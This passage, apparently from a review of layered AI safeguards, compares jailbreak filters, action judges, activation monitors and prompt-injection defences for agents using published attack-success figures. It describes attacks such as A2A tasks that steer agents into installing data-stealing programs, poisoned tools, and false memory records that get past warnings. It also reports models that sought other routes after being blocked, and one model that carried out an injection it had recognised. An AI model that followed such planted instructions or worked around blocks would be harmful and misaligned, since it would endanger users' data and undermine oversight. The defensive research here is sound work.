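The fifteen pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard classifier had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. No pair's failures were clearly more correlated than those of two runs of the same attack without safeguards, so these figures aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses. Only five pairs were above the control value of 0.620, and the highest exceeded it by 0.026, while the three unprotected comparisons differed among themselves by 0.094.

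This doesn't mean the safeguards fail independently. They plainly don't, but the experiment can't attribute the overlap to how any two of them work.

The six pairs that include the guard classifier had correlations (φ) from 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values are not evidence that the guard has different weaknesses from the other safeguards. Only 3% of attacks got past the guard, compared with about 74% for most of the others. When miss rates differ that much, φ cannot exceed about 0.10, however much the failures overlap. The correlation between the guard and the word-likelihood filter is roughly at that limit.

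### What the assembled stack let through

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might estimate how often attacks would still succeed against the full stack by counting the goals that the attacker achieved against every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of direct attacks on the full stack.

| Safeguards around Vicuna | Estimate from separate tests | Measured attack success | Best single safeguard |
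|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard classifier | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Odd-token filter and altered copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The estimate was too low for all five stacks where the measurement was precise enough to tell. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone. Six safeguards together reduced attack success by about seven percentage points compared with the best of the six, less than half the reduction estimated from testing each one separately.

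Alotaibi and Ahmed say the gap comes from interactions between safeguards. For the pairs, a simpler explanation is that an automated attack succeeds partly by luck, and the estimate counts a goal only if the attack succeeded in every separate test. Two runs against unprotected Vicuna, each succeeding on 74% of goals with a correlation of 0.620, would both succeed on about 67%. Even with no safeguards, the estimate would therefore be seven percentage points too low, and the gaps for the four real pairs were between seven and nine points. The practical warning still holds, because anybody who combines separate tests in this way will make the same error.

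Interactions between safeguards explain the false refusals much better. On 100 harmless prompts, Vicuna alone refused 8%, and adding a single safeguard gave rates from 8% to 39%. For 60% of the prompts, at least one of these seven configurations refused, so a developer might have expected the same rate from the stack. The stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that Vicuna had not refused with any single safeguard. Luck can't explain this, because nobody was searching for prompts and the result was the same in all three repetitions. The priming instruction and the altered copies both change what the model generates, and the researchers think that together they cause refusals that neither causes alone.

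As suggested in the theory section, safeguards should ideally wrongly block the same requests. The mistakes of these safeguards did overlap, so 60% of harmless requests were blocked by at least one safeguard, rather than the 81% expected if the mistakes were independent. But assembling the stack cancelled this benefit. The full stack refused 83% of the first set of harmless prompts and 398 of 400 in a separate set. The guard classifier alone refused 26% of the first set, and its security was statistically indistinguishable from the full stack's.

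### A strong guard under a different attack

The guard's success depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with a second kind of automated attack, which considered only about a thirtieth as many prompts per goal. It was less successful than the first attack against Vicuna alone (22% versus 74%) but more successful against Vicuna with the guard (19% versus 3%).

The second kind of attack failed 81% of the time with the guard and 78% of the time without it. The two sets of runs used different prompts, but they give little sign that the guard added much protection against this attack. The paper describes the guard as still useful because of the 81% figure. A developer who tested only the first attack would have kept the guard and discarded everything else.

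Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength and its overlap with others depend on the particular combination of stack, attacker and model. For example, the word-likelihood filter blocked every prompt in one older, static attack but none of the hundred prompts in the main adaptive attack.

### The same stack around a more robust model

The study also puts the same kinds of safeguard around two models with very different refusal robustness and attacks both, which the filter experiments mostly did not do.

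| | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, model alone | 74% | 15% |
| Attack success, six safeguards without the guard | 57% | 6% |
| Attack success, all seven safeguards | 2% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts refused, model alone | 8% | 50% |
| Harmless prompts refused, all seven safeguards | 83% | 100% |

Llama 2 was more secure than Vicuna in every comparison, so the models' scores correctly predicted which system would be safer, but they didn't predict the level of risk. The models' scores differed by 59 percentage points, while the full systems differed by about two, with attacks succeeding 7 times in 300 on the Vicuna system and never on the Llama 2 system. However, two models this far apart are easy to rank, and Llama 2, the more robust one, also refused half the harmless prompts.

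Llama 2's score also overstated its robustness. The researchers took prompts that the attack had developed against the altered-copies safeguard and tried them on Llama 2 with no safeguard. These prompts succeeded on 42% of goals, compared with 15% for the prompts developed against the model itself. The original search had missed weaknesses that the other prompts exploited, so a tester who relied on that search alone would have underestimated their success rate by almost a factor of three.

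Llama 2 also had a safeguard that mostly duplicated its own refusals. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but the results with the probe had a correlation of 0.965 with the results for Llama 2 alone, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The odd-token filter blocked only 295 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.520 with those of the unprotected model, so it was stopping many attacks that would have succeeded. The number of prompts a filter blocks therefore doesn't show how many successful attacks it prevents.

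Other comparisons were impossible on Llama 2. The attack succeeded so rarely that the correlations between unprotected runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, too unstable to use as a control. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only where safeguards are weak, which seriously limits its use for assessing a modern stack. Their two models are also small and old, and they tested only single-message jailbreaks.

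### Rules and model judges

Yang's study covers newer models and a different kind of safeguard, but has no adaptive attacker. It tests five checks on 1,119 written examples of actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands, of which 560 are labeled as ones that should be blocked. One check is a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four are language models, which Yang calls judges, that decide whether to allow the action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. The judges are Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5.

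The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time. Both missed 7 of the actions, or 1.3%.

Haiku also missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If Haiku and Opus failed independently, the actions missed by both would be 1.1% of the total, but they were 5.2%, or 29 actions. Haiku caught 89% of all dangerous actions but only about half of those that Opus missed. The correlation between the two judges' failures is about 0.43.

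Yang converts these results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", which is the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of dangerous actions. It is defined as

*n* = ln P(all miss) / ln *g*,

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.105, so *n* is the power to which 0.105 must be raised to get 0.052, which is 1.32. Two judges are therefore worth 1.32 independent ones. The rules and Opus are worth 2.06, slightly more than two because they failed together a little less often than independence predicts.

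The second judge cut the share of missed actions in half, whereas an independent judge would have cut it by nine-tenths. The scale is logarithmic, so 1.32 doesn't mean that the second judge was a third as useful as the first.

The minimum value is 1 when two layers have equal miss rates and fail on exactly the same actions, but the minimum is higher when their miss rates differ. For example, one crude blocklist missed 86% of dangerous actions. Pairing it with any judge would give at least 1.83 even if their failures overlapped as much as possible, so the measured values of 1.91 to 1.97 are only weak evidence of independence. Yang therefore reports the minimum alongside each result.

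Using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang added a DeepSeek model to the comparison, pairing it with another judge was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.43 layers, depending on the other judge and the definition of a miss. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges had an average failure correlation of 0.391 on a general evaluation task. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

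### A better score that added nothing

Adding layers to an existing stack gives the clearest evidence against judging safeguards separately. The three Claude judges together failed to stop 32 of the 560 dangerous actions, and Yang tested how many of those 32 each additional layer would catch.

| Layer added to the three Claude judges | Dangerous actions it misses alone | Of the 32, how many it catches |
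|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 28 |
| Rules with an extra pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 13 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 |

The extra rule pack reduced the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the stack. Nearly all its gains came on the set of cloud and infrastructure actions, where all four judges already caught every additional action it caught. This is redundant hardening as the theory section defined it, and, as predicted, the rules' remaining failures on that set overlapped more with the judges' failures.

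GPT-5.5 had the best score of the four layers but caught fewer than half as many of the 32 actions as the rules did. This comparison depends on how requests for human review are counted. The table counts them as misses because they don't stop the action by themselves. If a person reliably handles them, GPT-5.5's miss rate falls from 9.8% to 1.4%, and it catches 21 of the 26 actions that then get past the Claude judges, while the rules catch 22. Yang found that five conclusions in the study changed depending on how the requests were counted. The extra rule pack added nothing under either definition.

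The blocklist was a different kind of safeguard from the judges, but it caught so little that the difference hardly mattered. A useful layer has to catch things the others miss, so it needs both different weaknesses and reasonable accuracy.

The rules were much less accurate outside the cases they were written for. Yang's project tuned them on one of the three sets of actions and added rules after seeing failures in another. The rules missed about 6% on those two sets but 53% on the third, which covered cloud and infrastructure. Yang also tried 558 risky shell commands from another team, counting a warning as a miss. The rules missed 431, and each Claude judge missed between 336 and 407. On these commands, the overlap between the rules' misses and each judge's misses was only about midway between independence and complete overlap.

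A test with criteria set in advance did not establish near-independence between the rules and the judges for any pair. The study therefore shows only that rules and judges can fail on different actions, and that the ones tested mostly did on these examples. An attacker who knew the rules could write actions that match none of them, and perhaps use the same text to target the judges. These rules only search text for patterns, whereas the permissions described earlier can check a file or a recipient.

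### Hard inputs or shared blind spots

Safeguards could fail on the same inputs because those inputs are difficult for any safeguard, or because the safeguards rely on the same clues. Adding a safeguard that uses different clues could help a lot if shared clues are the cause, but the new safeguard may fail as well if the inputs are difficult for any safeguard.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often the attack achieved each goal on the unprotected model. Adjusting for difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama 2. Yang measured the difficulty of an action by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on which layers were included and how misses were counted.

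Neither method can tell whether safeguards fail together because an input is difficult or because they share a weakness. If every judge ignores the same warning sign, each action with that sign will defeat most of the judges, so Yang's method will classify it as difficult and attribute the joint failures to difficulty. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a goal might be easy to achieve on the bare model because of a weakness that the safeguards share with it. To check this, they would need to change the underlying model while keeping the safeguards fixed, but their probes had to be retrained for each model. The way the benchmark was written and errors by the automated grader could also have created some of the overlap.

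Yang's results suggest that how hard a dangerous action is to detect depends on the method. The rules caught 28 of the 32 actions that all three Claude judges missed. Yang also tested whether disguised commands might fool several judges at once. Both judges in a pair missed these commands less often than they missed other dangerous actions, although the numbers were small.

### Do filters catch what the model fails to refuse?

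The overlap that matters most for this question is between failures of a model's own refusals and failures of the safeguards around it. Yang doesn't measure this overlap. The study assumes an attacker already controls the agent and tests only whether the checks would stop the actions the agent proposes.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) directly measures how much the failures of different safeguards overlap. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions each, which ask for the same thing but differ in how openly they state the harmful aim. Gemma 4 31B, a recent open-weight model, had eight chances to answer each version. It answered 12 of the 647 bluntest versions at least once, and 340 of the most indirect ones. Karne then tested seven classifiers on the same requests, each set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

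The table gives the results for the indirect versions. The last column is calculated from Karne's published rates, where the two failures are Gemma answering the request and the request not being flagged.

| Classifier | Flags, of requests Gemma refused | Flags, of requests Gemma answered | φ with Gemma's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 0.08 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 0.16 |
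| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 0.31 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 0.46 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 0.49 |

Every classifier caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. The first four read only the text, while the last three read Gemma's activations and have the highest correlations with its failures. The attention probe caught fewer than one in four of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. It could still look excellent on an ordinary benchmark, because it flagged 99% of the bluntest requests.

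How many harmful requests get through depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Gemma alone answers 53% of the indirect requests. Adding Llama Guard 3 would lower that to about 50%, while adding gpt-oss-safeguard would lower it to about 24%, even though the refusal score is the same in both systems.

Of the 21 possible pairs of classifiers, 15 missed requests together more often than they would have if their misses were independent, mostly by small margins. Karne then had each pair block a request if either classifier flagged it, and held the pair to the same 1% false positive rate as a single classifier. No pair did better than the best single classifier.

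Karne also has some evidence that Gemma and the classifiers share a mechanism. Both seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne took the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for blunt and indirect requests and added it to the activations for indirect requests, without changing their text. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, while random changes of the same size had no effect. Adding a difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it shows the cause in only one classifier. For Gemma, the evidence is that its internal readings change in the same direction.

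Qwen3Guard detected 24% of the requests Gemma answered before further training on requests with varied wording, and 89% afterward. The training also raised its false positive rate on harmless prompts that contain violent words from 0.4% to 9%. A developer can therefore train a filter on a model's failures to catch more of them, but has to check what else changes.

### Monitoring a model through its own activations

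*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) helps explain why activation-based classifiers overlap so much with refusals. The paper tested 38 ways of reading activations across 15 open-weight models. Classifiers that read activations just before the model began its answer did best, catching 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false positive rate.

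But those classifiers were largely detecting the model's decision to refuse. Part of their advantage came from refusals that the researchers' scoring program missed. Classifiers that read the activations at the end of the user's request were more independent of the model's decision, but worse at detecting reworded harmful prompts.

A classifier that mostly detects the model's tendency to refuse can't help with a request that the model has no tendency to refuse. If hardening the model through further training makes it refuse more prompts, the classifier may flag more of them too. Testing the classifier alone would then show an improvement, even though the hardened model already stops those attacks without it.

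The most likely way to extend Yang's results to refusals is to treat the model as another judge. Its failures should then overlap more with those of a filter made from a language model than with those of a fixed rule. Karne's results support the part about language-model filters for harmful requests typed by a user. None of these studies tests the part about fixed rules, or measures the overlap for indirect prompt injection.

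A company also cannot estimate how often attacks will get through by multiplying its model's attack success rate by one of Yang's joint miss rates. Suppose an agent follows 10% of planted instructions, and the rules and a judge together miss 1.3% of dangerous actions. Multiplying gives 0.13%, but that estimate is right only if the actions this agent proposes under attack are as easy to detect as Yang's written examples. A more robust model might follow only the most plausible instructions, and the resulting actions could be harder for the checks to recognise. To find out, a tester would have to attack the agent and run the checks on the actions it actually proposes.

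## Experiments on agents: front ends, permissions and the choice of model

In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) attacked complete agents and recorded which layer decided each outcome. Han paired three front ends (Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and two other agent programs, openclaw and hermes) with five recent models from Chinese developers. In each run, a hostile agent sent the target a task over A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other work. The task was meant to make the target install a program that would send out decoy secrets. Han ran each of three versions of the attack 20 times on each of the 15 pairings, for 900 runs in total.

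Software between the front end and the model saved every exchange, so it was possible to tell a refusal by the model from a block by the front end. An AI judge classified each run twice, and a person settled the 10% of runs where the two verdicts differed or the judge could not decide.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 451 | 50.1% |
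| The model began the attack but abandoned it midway | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model did what the attacker wanted, but the front end blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

### Fewer refusals and fewer successful attacks

The next table splits the runs by front end, 300 for each. The middle column combines the two outcomes in which something stopped the attack after the model had started carrying it out.

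| Front end | Refused | Stopped later | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| hermes | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| openclaw | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% |

The same five models ran on all three front ends. They refused less often on openclaw than on Claude Code, yet attacks on openclaw succeeded only about half as often. When a model did not refuse, the attack succeeded 83% of the time on Claude Code and 37% on openclaw. Ranking the front ends by refusal rate would therefore put Claude Code and openclaw in the wrong order, although it would correctly identify hermes as the safest of the three.

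Openclaw's own controls can't account for all 123 of its runs in the middle column. The three front ends together blocked only 82 runs, so the model itself must have stopped partway in at least 41 of the 123. If late refusals count as refusals, openclaw's refusal rate rises from 35% to at least 49%, while Claude Code's is between 46% and 55%. The mismatch between refusals and security may therefore come partly from how the study counts refusals. A benchmark that tests one step in isolation, as b3 does, would also miss late refusals.

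Results for kimi-k2.7-code show the front end's contribution more clearly. In one version of the attack, the model never fully resisted on openclaw, but no attack succeeded. The same attack on the same model succeeded 35% of the time on hermes and 100% on Claude Code. A tester who looked only at refusals on openclaw would have given the model the worst possible score, even though the attack never succeeded there.

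Han also found that when the front end blocked a model's first try, the model often looked for another way to do the same thing. A block therefore works only if it covers every route to the harmful result. Only one of the 15 pairings, glm-5.3 on openclaw, withstood all three versions of the attack.

### How the front end changes what a model refuses

The models refused more on hermes because hermes begins every message from another agent with a notice warning that the sender is untrusted. Openclaw's notice covers only how the message arrived. Claude Code has no built-in support for A2A and adds no notice.

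Han tested the warning's effect on the model and attack for which hermes differed most from the other two front ends. On hermes, deepseek-v4-pro had refused all 20 attacks, while the same attack succeeded 90% and 95% of the time on the others. When Han replaced the warning with a neutral notice, attacks on hermes succeeded 60% of the time. In a separate test, a warning about tools cut the success rate of a malicious tool from 95% to zero. These effects are probably larger than average, because Han chose the pairing with the biggest gap.

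A refusal rate measured inside an agent therefore depends partly on the front end. The model's parameters were the same with and without the warning, so a benchmark that describes incoming messages differently from the finished product may give a very different score.

In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) later added notices to openclaw and Claude Code and repeated one of the three attacks. Each figure below comes from 100 runs, 20 on each of the five models.

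| Notice on incoming messages | openclaw: not refused | openclaw: attack succeeded | Claude Code: not refused | Claude Code: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 84% | 73% | 74% | 68% |
| States only the channel | 69% | 49% | 42% | 32% |
| Warns that the sender is untrusted | 28% | 18% | 13% | 2% |

The warning cut the attack success rate by 55 percentage points on openclaw and 66 on Claude Code, without any change to the models. However, the warning is only text, and it works only if the model treats it as true. When the attacker's message misstated its origin, the share of attacks that models on Claude Code did not refuse rose from 13% to 52%, even with the warning. On hermes the share rose from 34% to 52%, and on openclaw there was no clear change.

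The first row of the table also weakens the earlier comparison of front ends. In the first study, this attack succeeded 35% of the time on openclaw and 57% on Claude Code. In the repeat, the rates were 73% and 68%, so openclaw went from being safer than Claude Code to slightly less safe. Han suggests that the developers may have updated the models without announcing it, and notes that one pairing had a lower limit on output length. A company can't assume that last month's ranking of two front ends still holds. The evidence for the effect of the notices is stronger, because agents also did worst without a notice in a smaller test that ran both versions on the same day.

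### Do the models keep their order?

*The Envelope Layer* also gives results by model, pooled over the three front ends. The table shows the share of attacks that each model did not refuse. Each figure is based on 60 runs.

| Model | Notice states only the channel | Notice warns of an untrusted sender | Warning, but the message lies about its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.8-max | 20% | 0% | 10% |
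| glm-5.3 | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 77% | 10% | 40% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 80% | 53% | 57% |
| kimi-k2.7-code | 95% | 62% | 95% |

Apart from ties, the models rank in the same order in every column, so someone who had tested all five with the weaker notice would have chosen well for a product with the stronger one. The percentages are much less predictable than the order. Deepseek-v4-pro looked about as weak as MiniMax-M3 under the weaker notice but was much closer to the best models under the stronger one. In a fourth condition, which combined the weaker notice with a false claim of origin, deepseek-v4-pro dropped to last place at 97%.

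In a November follow-up, *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) found a larger reversal. Han gave agents a malicious tool disguised as a computer status checker, then had a user make an ordinary request for a status check. The study used the same three front ends with three of the models, again for 900 main runs. With no safeguard, the models called the tool in 90.6% of runs. A label with instructions to read the tool's code first, and not to use the tool if they couldn't, cut this to 9.4%. When the agent's memory also held a false record that the user had approved the tool, the rate rose to 61.7%. A note that the memory was unverified lowered it to 4.4%.

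| Model | Label only | Label and false memory | Label, false memory and note |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| glm-5.3 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.3% | 78.3% | 13.3% |

With the label alone, deepseek-v4-pro was the most secure of the three models, but with a false memory it was the least secure. A benchmark without a memory could not have revealed this weakness, which matters because many office assistants remember past work.

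The three front ends blocked no attacks in these 900 runs, although the same versions had blocked 82 in the first study. How much a front end protects an agent depends on whether its controls cover the attack. If they don't, the outcome depends almost entirely on how the model responds. In the follow-up, most runs in which the model called the tool ended with stolen data.

The label's wording strongly affected how often models called the tool. On Claude Code, models still called it in 86.7% of runs when a shorter label asked them to review the tool's behaviour but did not require them to read its code. They still called it in 96.7% of runs when the label was as long as the effective one but did not require them to read the code.

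Han also measured how the effective label affects task completion. When the tool was harmless, the label cut the share of runs that called it from 92.8% to 51.7%, but task completion fell only from 98.9% to 96.7% because the models found other ways to get the information. When the malicious tool was the only way to do the task, the label cut data theft from 100% to 1.7%, but completion fell from 100% to 34.4%. In 76.1% of those runs, secrets still ended up in the conversation or in a file on the user's machine, but did not reach the attacker.

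All three studies have limits that matter for prediction. Each pairing had only 20 runs per condition, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. The first two studies used variations on a single attack principle, with scripts that didn't adapt to the target's answers. They also had no tiered permissions, so any agent with a valid login could ask for anything. A rule against installing software at another agent's request, if it covered every route, would have stopped these attacks whether or not the model refused.

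### Twelve front ends and eighteen models

A larger study suggests that the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of front end. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models on 11 software libraries for building agents and on one direct connection to the model. In each of the 45 scenarios, a tool's description or output contained planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the roughly 9,200 runs that gave a result.

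Success rates by model ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Nine of the 12 front ends, including the direct connection, had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Han cites similar evidence from Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Over its 60,112 evaluations, front-end design explained 0.5% of the variation in safety results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

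This is consistent with the experiments with notices. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all the libraries and found none that deliberately checked tool descriptions for planted instructions. A front end that passes everything to the model and carries out whatever the model returns should do about as well as the model alone. Hermes did better in the first of Han's studies because it added a warning.

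Within these averages, the success rate also varied among the nine similar front ends. The gap between the best and worst was about ten percentage points for a typical model and 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of those it identified the attack as a prompt injection and still carried it out.

Three front ends differed clearly from the rest, though not because of any deliberate defence. One had a rate of 34.4%, which the researchers attribute to the way it presents tools as program code. Another had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects any tool with the same name as an existing one. The third, AG2, had a rate of 4.6%, and its rate was low for every model because its software rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker wanted, even when the model requested it. Nova Pro's poor score would therefore greatly overstate the danger on AG2.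 Shaikh and Montaruli nevertheless warn against choosing AG2 for security, because a different configuration of the same library could let those calls through.

Their success rate covers outcomes of very different severity. A secret demonstrably reached the attacker's server in only 12.1% of the successes, partly because many of the malicious tools in the test were stand-ins that sent nothing. A run also counted as a success if the agent read a planted file or made a call that carried the attacker's address.

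### Designs that assume the model will be deceived

Notices and labels make the model less likely to be deceived, while permissions and certain agent designs limit what it can do if it is. The simplest principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. For the request about the Lyon supplier, the office assistant needs to send only one message, to Priya. The Progent system applies this principle to individual requests, with rules on which tools the agent may call and with what arguments.

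If the rules are right, no planted text can make the assistant write to an outsider, though the model still decides what to tell Priya. A system that derives its rules automatically from each request must also derive them correctly, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which separates untrusted data from control of the agent. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. For the sales manager, the program would find the supplier's latest email, extract the name of the contract, open that contract, extract the renewal date and send it to Priya. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the name and the date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before any consequential step.

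A line planted in the email can't add a step that forwards the contract, even if the attack succeeds against the second model, because the program is written before that model reads the email. The email could still name the wrong contract, and Priya would then get the wrong date. The guarantee also depends on a correct policy. If the manager had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address the email gave, only the policy could prevent a reply to an unacceptable address.

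Planning before reading makes a tool's output harder to use. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, explains that an ordinary agent can work out the output's format by looking at it, while CaMeL has to write code for the output before seeing it. To get reasonable performance, the researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output, which they consider a modest, one-time job. A company that skipped this step might blame the design for failures caused by poor documentation.

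Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe a wider range of options in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In the strictest pattern, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never receives the result, so planted text in the result can't influence it. The assistant couldn't carry out the sales manager's request under this pattern, because it has to read the email to learn which contract to open. A looser pattern fixes the steps in advance but lets the model read text while carrying them out. The assistant could then do the job, and an attacker couldn't add a recipient, but planted text could change the wording of the message to Priya.

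Meta's "rule of two", also from 2025, is easier to apply to an existing product. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The office assistant has all three, so the company would have to remove one or have someone approve its actions.

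If the company removed the assistant's ability to send messages or change anything, a planted instruction could not cause a contract to leak, whatever the model did. The assistant could still give the manager a false summary, and preventing that would still depend on the model. The manager, rather than the assistant, would also have to send the message to Priya. If the company instead required people to approve these actions, security would depend on how carefully they read what they approved.

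### What these designs cost in completed tasks

Most researchers compare such defences using AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks in simulated settings such as a bank or a workplace chat. It checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Its standard attacks are static. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies of attacks on agents and found that few of them tested defences against adaptive attackers and that most involved single agents.

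Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, added an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrites the planted text over six rounds using only each version's success rate as feedback. They tested it against ten defences. The table shows some of the results for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, an older and easily deceived model.

| Defence | Kind | Adaptive attack success | Loss of completed tasks without an attack |
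|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.4% | – |
| PIGuard | Filter | 28.0% | a quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 15.4% | a quarter to a half |
| Progent | Limits on tool calls | 7.7% | at most 7 points |
| DRIFT | Limits on tool calls, plus a model that checks for injections | 6.4% | 18 points |

PIGuard had stopped every static attack, so it would have ranked first in this table on the standard benchmark. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. They note that CaMeL and ROPE, another defence from some of the same researchers, are immune to changes in an attack's wording if their policies are correct. Their attacker was weaker than the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which knew the defences in detail, so even the better figures may overstate how well the defences work.

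Attacks succeeded more often when the user left the action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. With no defence and the static attack, GPT-4o-mini followed the attacker in 87.5% of these cases, compared with at most 64% for any type of request that named the action. Under adaptive attack, filters were also weaker on open-ended tasks, because planted text can pass for an ordinary item on the list. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of task. Progent and DRIFT often did so by limiting the agent to reading, which presumably also stops it from doing what is on the user's list.

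A robust model makes these defences harder to evaluate. Without any defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the static attack in only 0.3% of cases. A company that tested DRIFT on Haiku with that attack would see almost no security benefit and a drop in completed tasks from 70.2% to 45.6%. The adaptive attack still succeeded against Haiku with DRIFT in 1.5% of cases.

The ranking of the models also changed with the defense. With PIGuard, a filter, adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With DRIFT, which limits tool calls, the rates were 6.4% and 9.0%. The second gap is small and the attacker wrote new text for each combination of model and defense, so this is weak evidence that Gemini is less secure than GPT-4o-mini with DRIFT. It does suggest that the large advantage Gemini had with PIGuard disappeared with DRIFT.

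### The same defences around two models

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) most directly tests whether a better model still matters once other safeguards are in place. It puts the same set of defences around two models, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and attacks every combination.

The attacks included false facts as well as instructions. For example, a user asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant, and one restaurant's description gives a false rating. An agent that relies on that rating will order from the wrong place, and a permission rule won't block the order because the user asked for one. PIPES therefore checks each part of a tool's output before the agent reads it. It checks whether the text is the kind of information that belongs in that field, so a restaurant's description can cover its food but can't set its rating. It also checks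 whether the text contradicts a more trusted source.

An attacker model had ten attempts at each goal and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. The table averages the results over six groups of tasks, using the paper's figures for each group.

| Defence | Attack success on Gemma | Attack success on Luna | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 21.6% | 63.1 |
| A model that reviews each action | 21.0% | 14.8% | 6.1 |
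| PromptArmor, a filter on tool outputs | 33.7% | 10.7% | 23.0 |
| DRIFT | 11.4% | 7.1% | 4.4 |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.2 |

Luna had the lower average under every defence, so the undefended scores predicted the ranking of the systems, but not how much the choice of model would matter. Without a defence, changing from Gemma to Luna prevented 63 successful attacks in every 100. With PIPES, it prevented about one. Even that difference is uncertain, because out of 195 attack goals, the attacker achieved four against Gemma with PIPES and three against Luna with PIPES.

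The choice of defence could matter more than the choice of model. Gemma with a reviewer was about as secure as Luna with no defence, and Gemma with PIPES was more secure than Luna with any of the other three defences.

A risk assessor also couldn't have worked out Luna's results from Gemma's. The reviewer cut attack success on Gemma by three-quarters. The same proportional cut would have brought the rate on Luna down to about 5%, but the measured rate was 14.8%. DRIFT and PromptArmor also removed a smaller share of the successful attacks on Luna than on Gemma. One would expect this if attacks that deceive a stronger model are also harder for other safeguards to catch. But the attacker wrote new text for each combination of model and defence, so the experiment doesn't show that the two failed on the same inputs.

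Some of the difference between the models may come from the design of the test. For three of the six groups of tasks, Kariyappa and colleagues built the attacks from Gemma's runs, and Luna had to continue from the point Gemma had reached. Attacks designed around Luna's behaviour might have worked better against it. Gemma was also the attacker and ran all the defences, so in the Gemma tests the agent and its reviewer were the same model.

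Luna was more secure but completed fewer tasks. With PIPES in place and no attack, Gemma scored 92.5% for task completion and Luna 86.5%. A company that used PIPES and chose Luna for its security would prevent one more successful attack out of 195 attack goals, but its task-completion score would be six percentage points lower. Gemma graded half of the task groups, though, and may have scored its own work more favourably.

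## Developers' tests of one model with and without its safeguards

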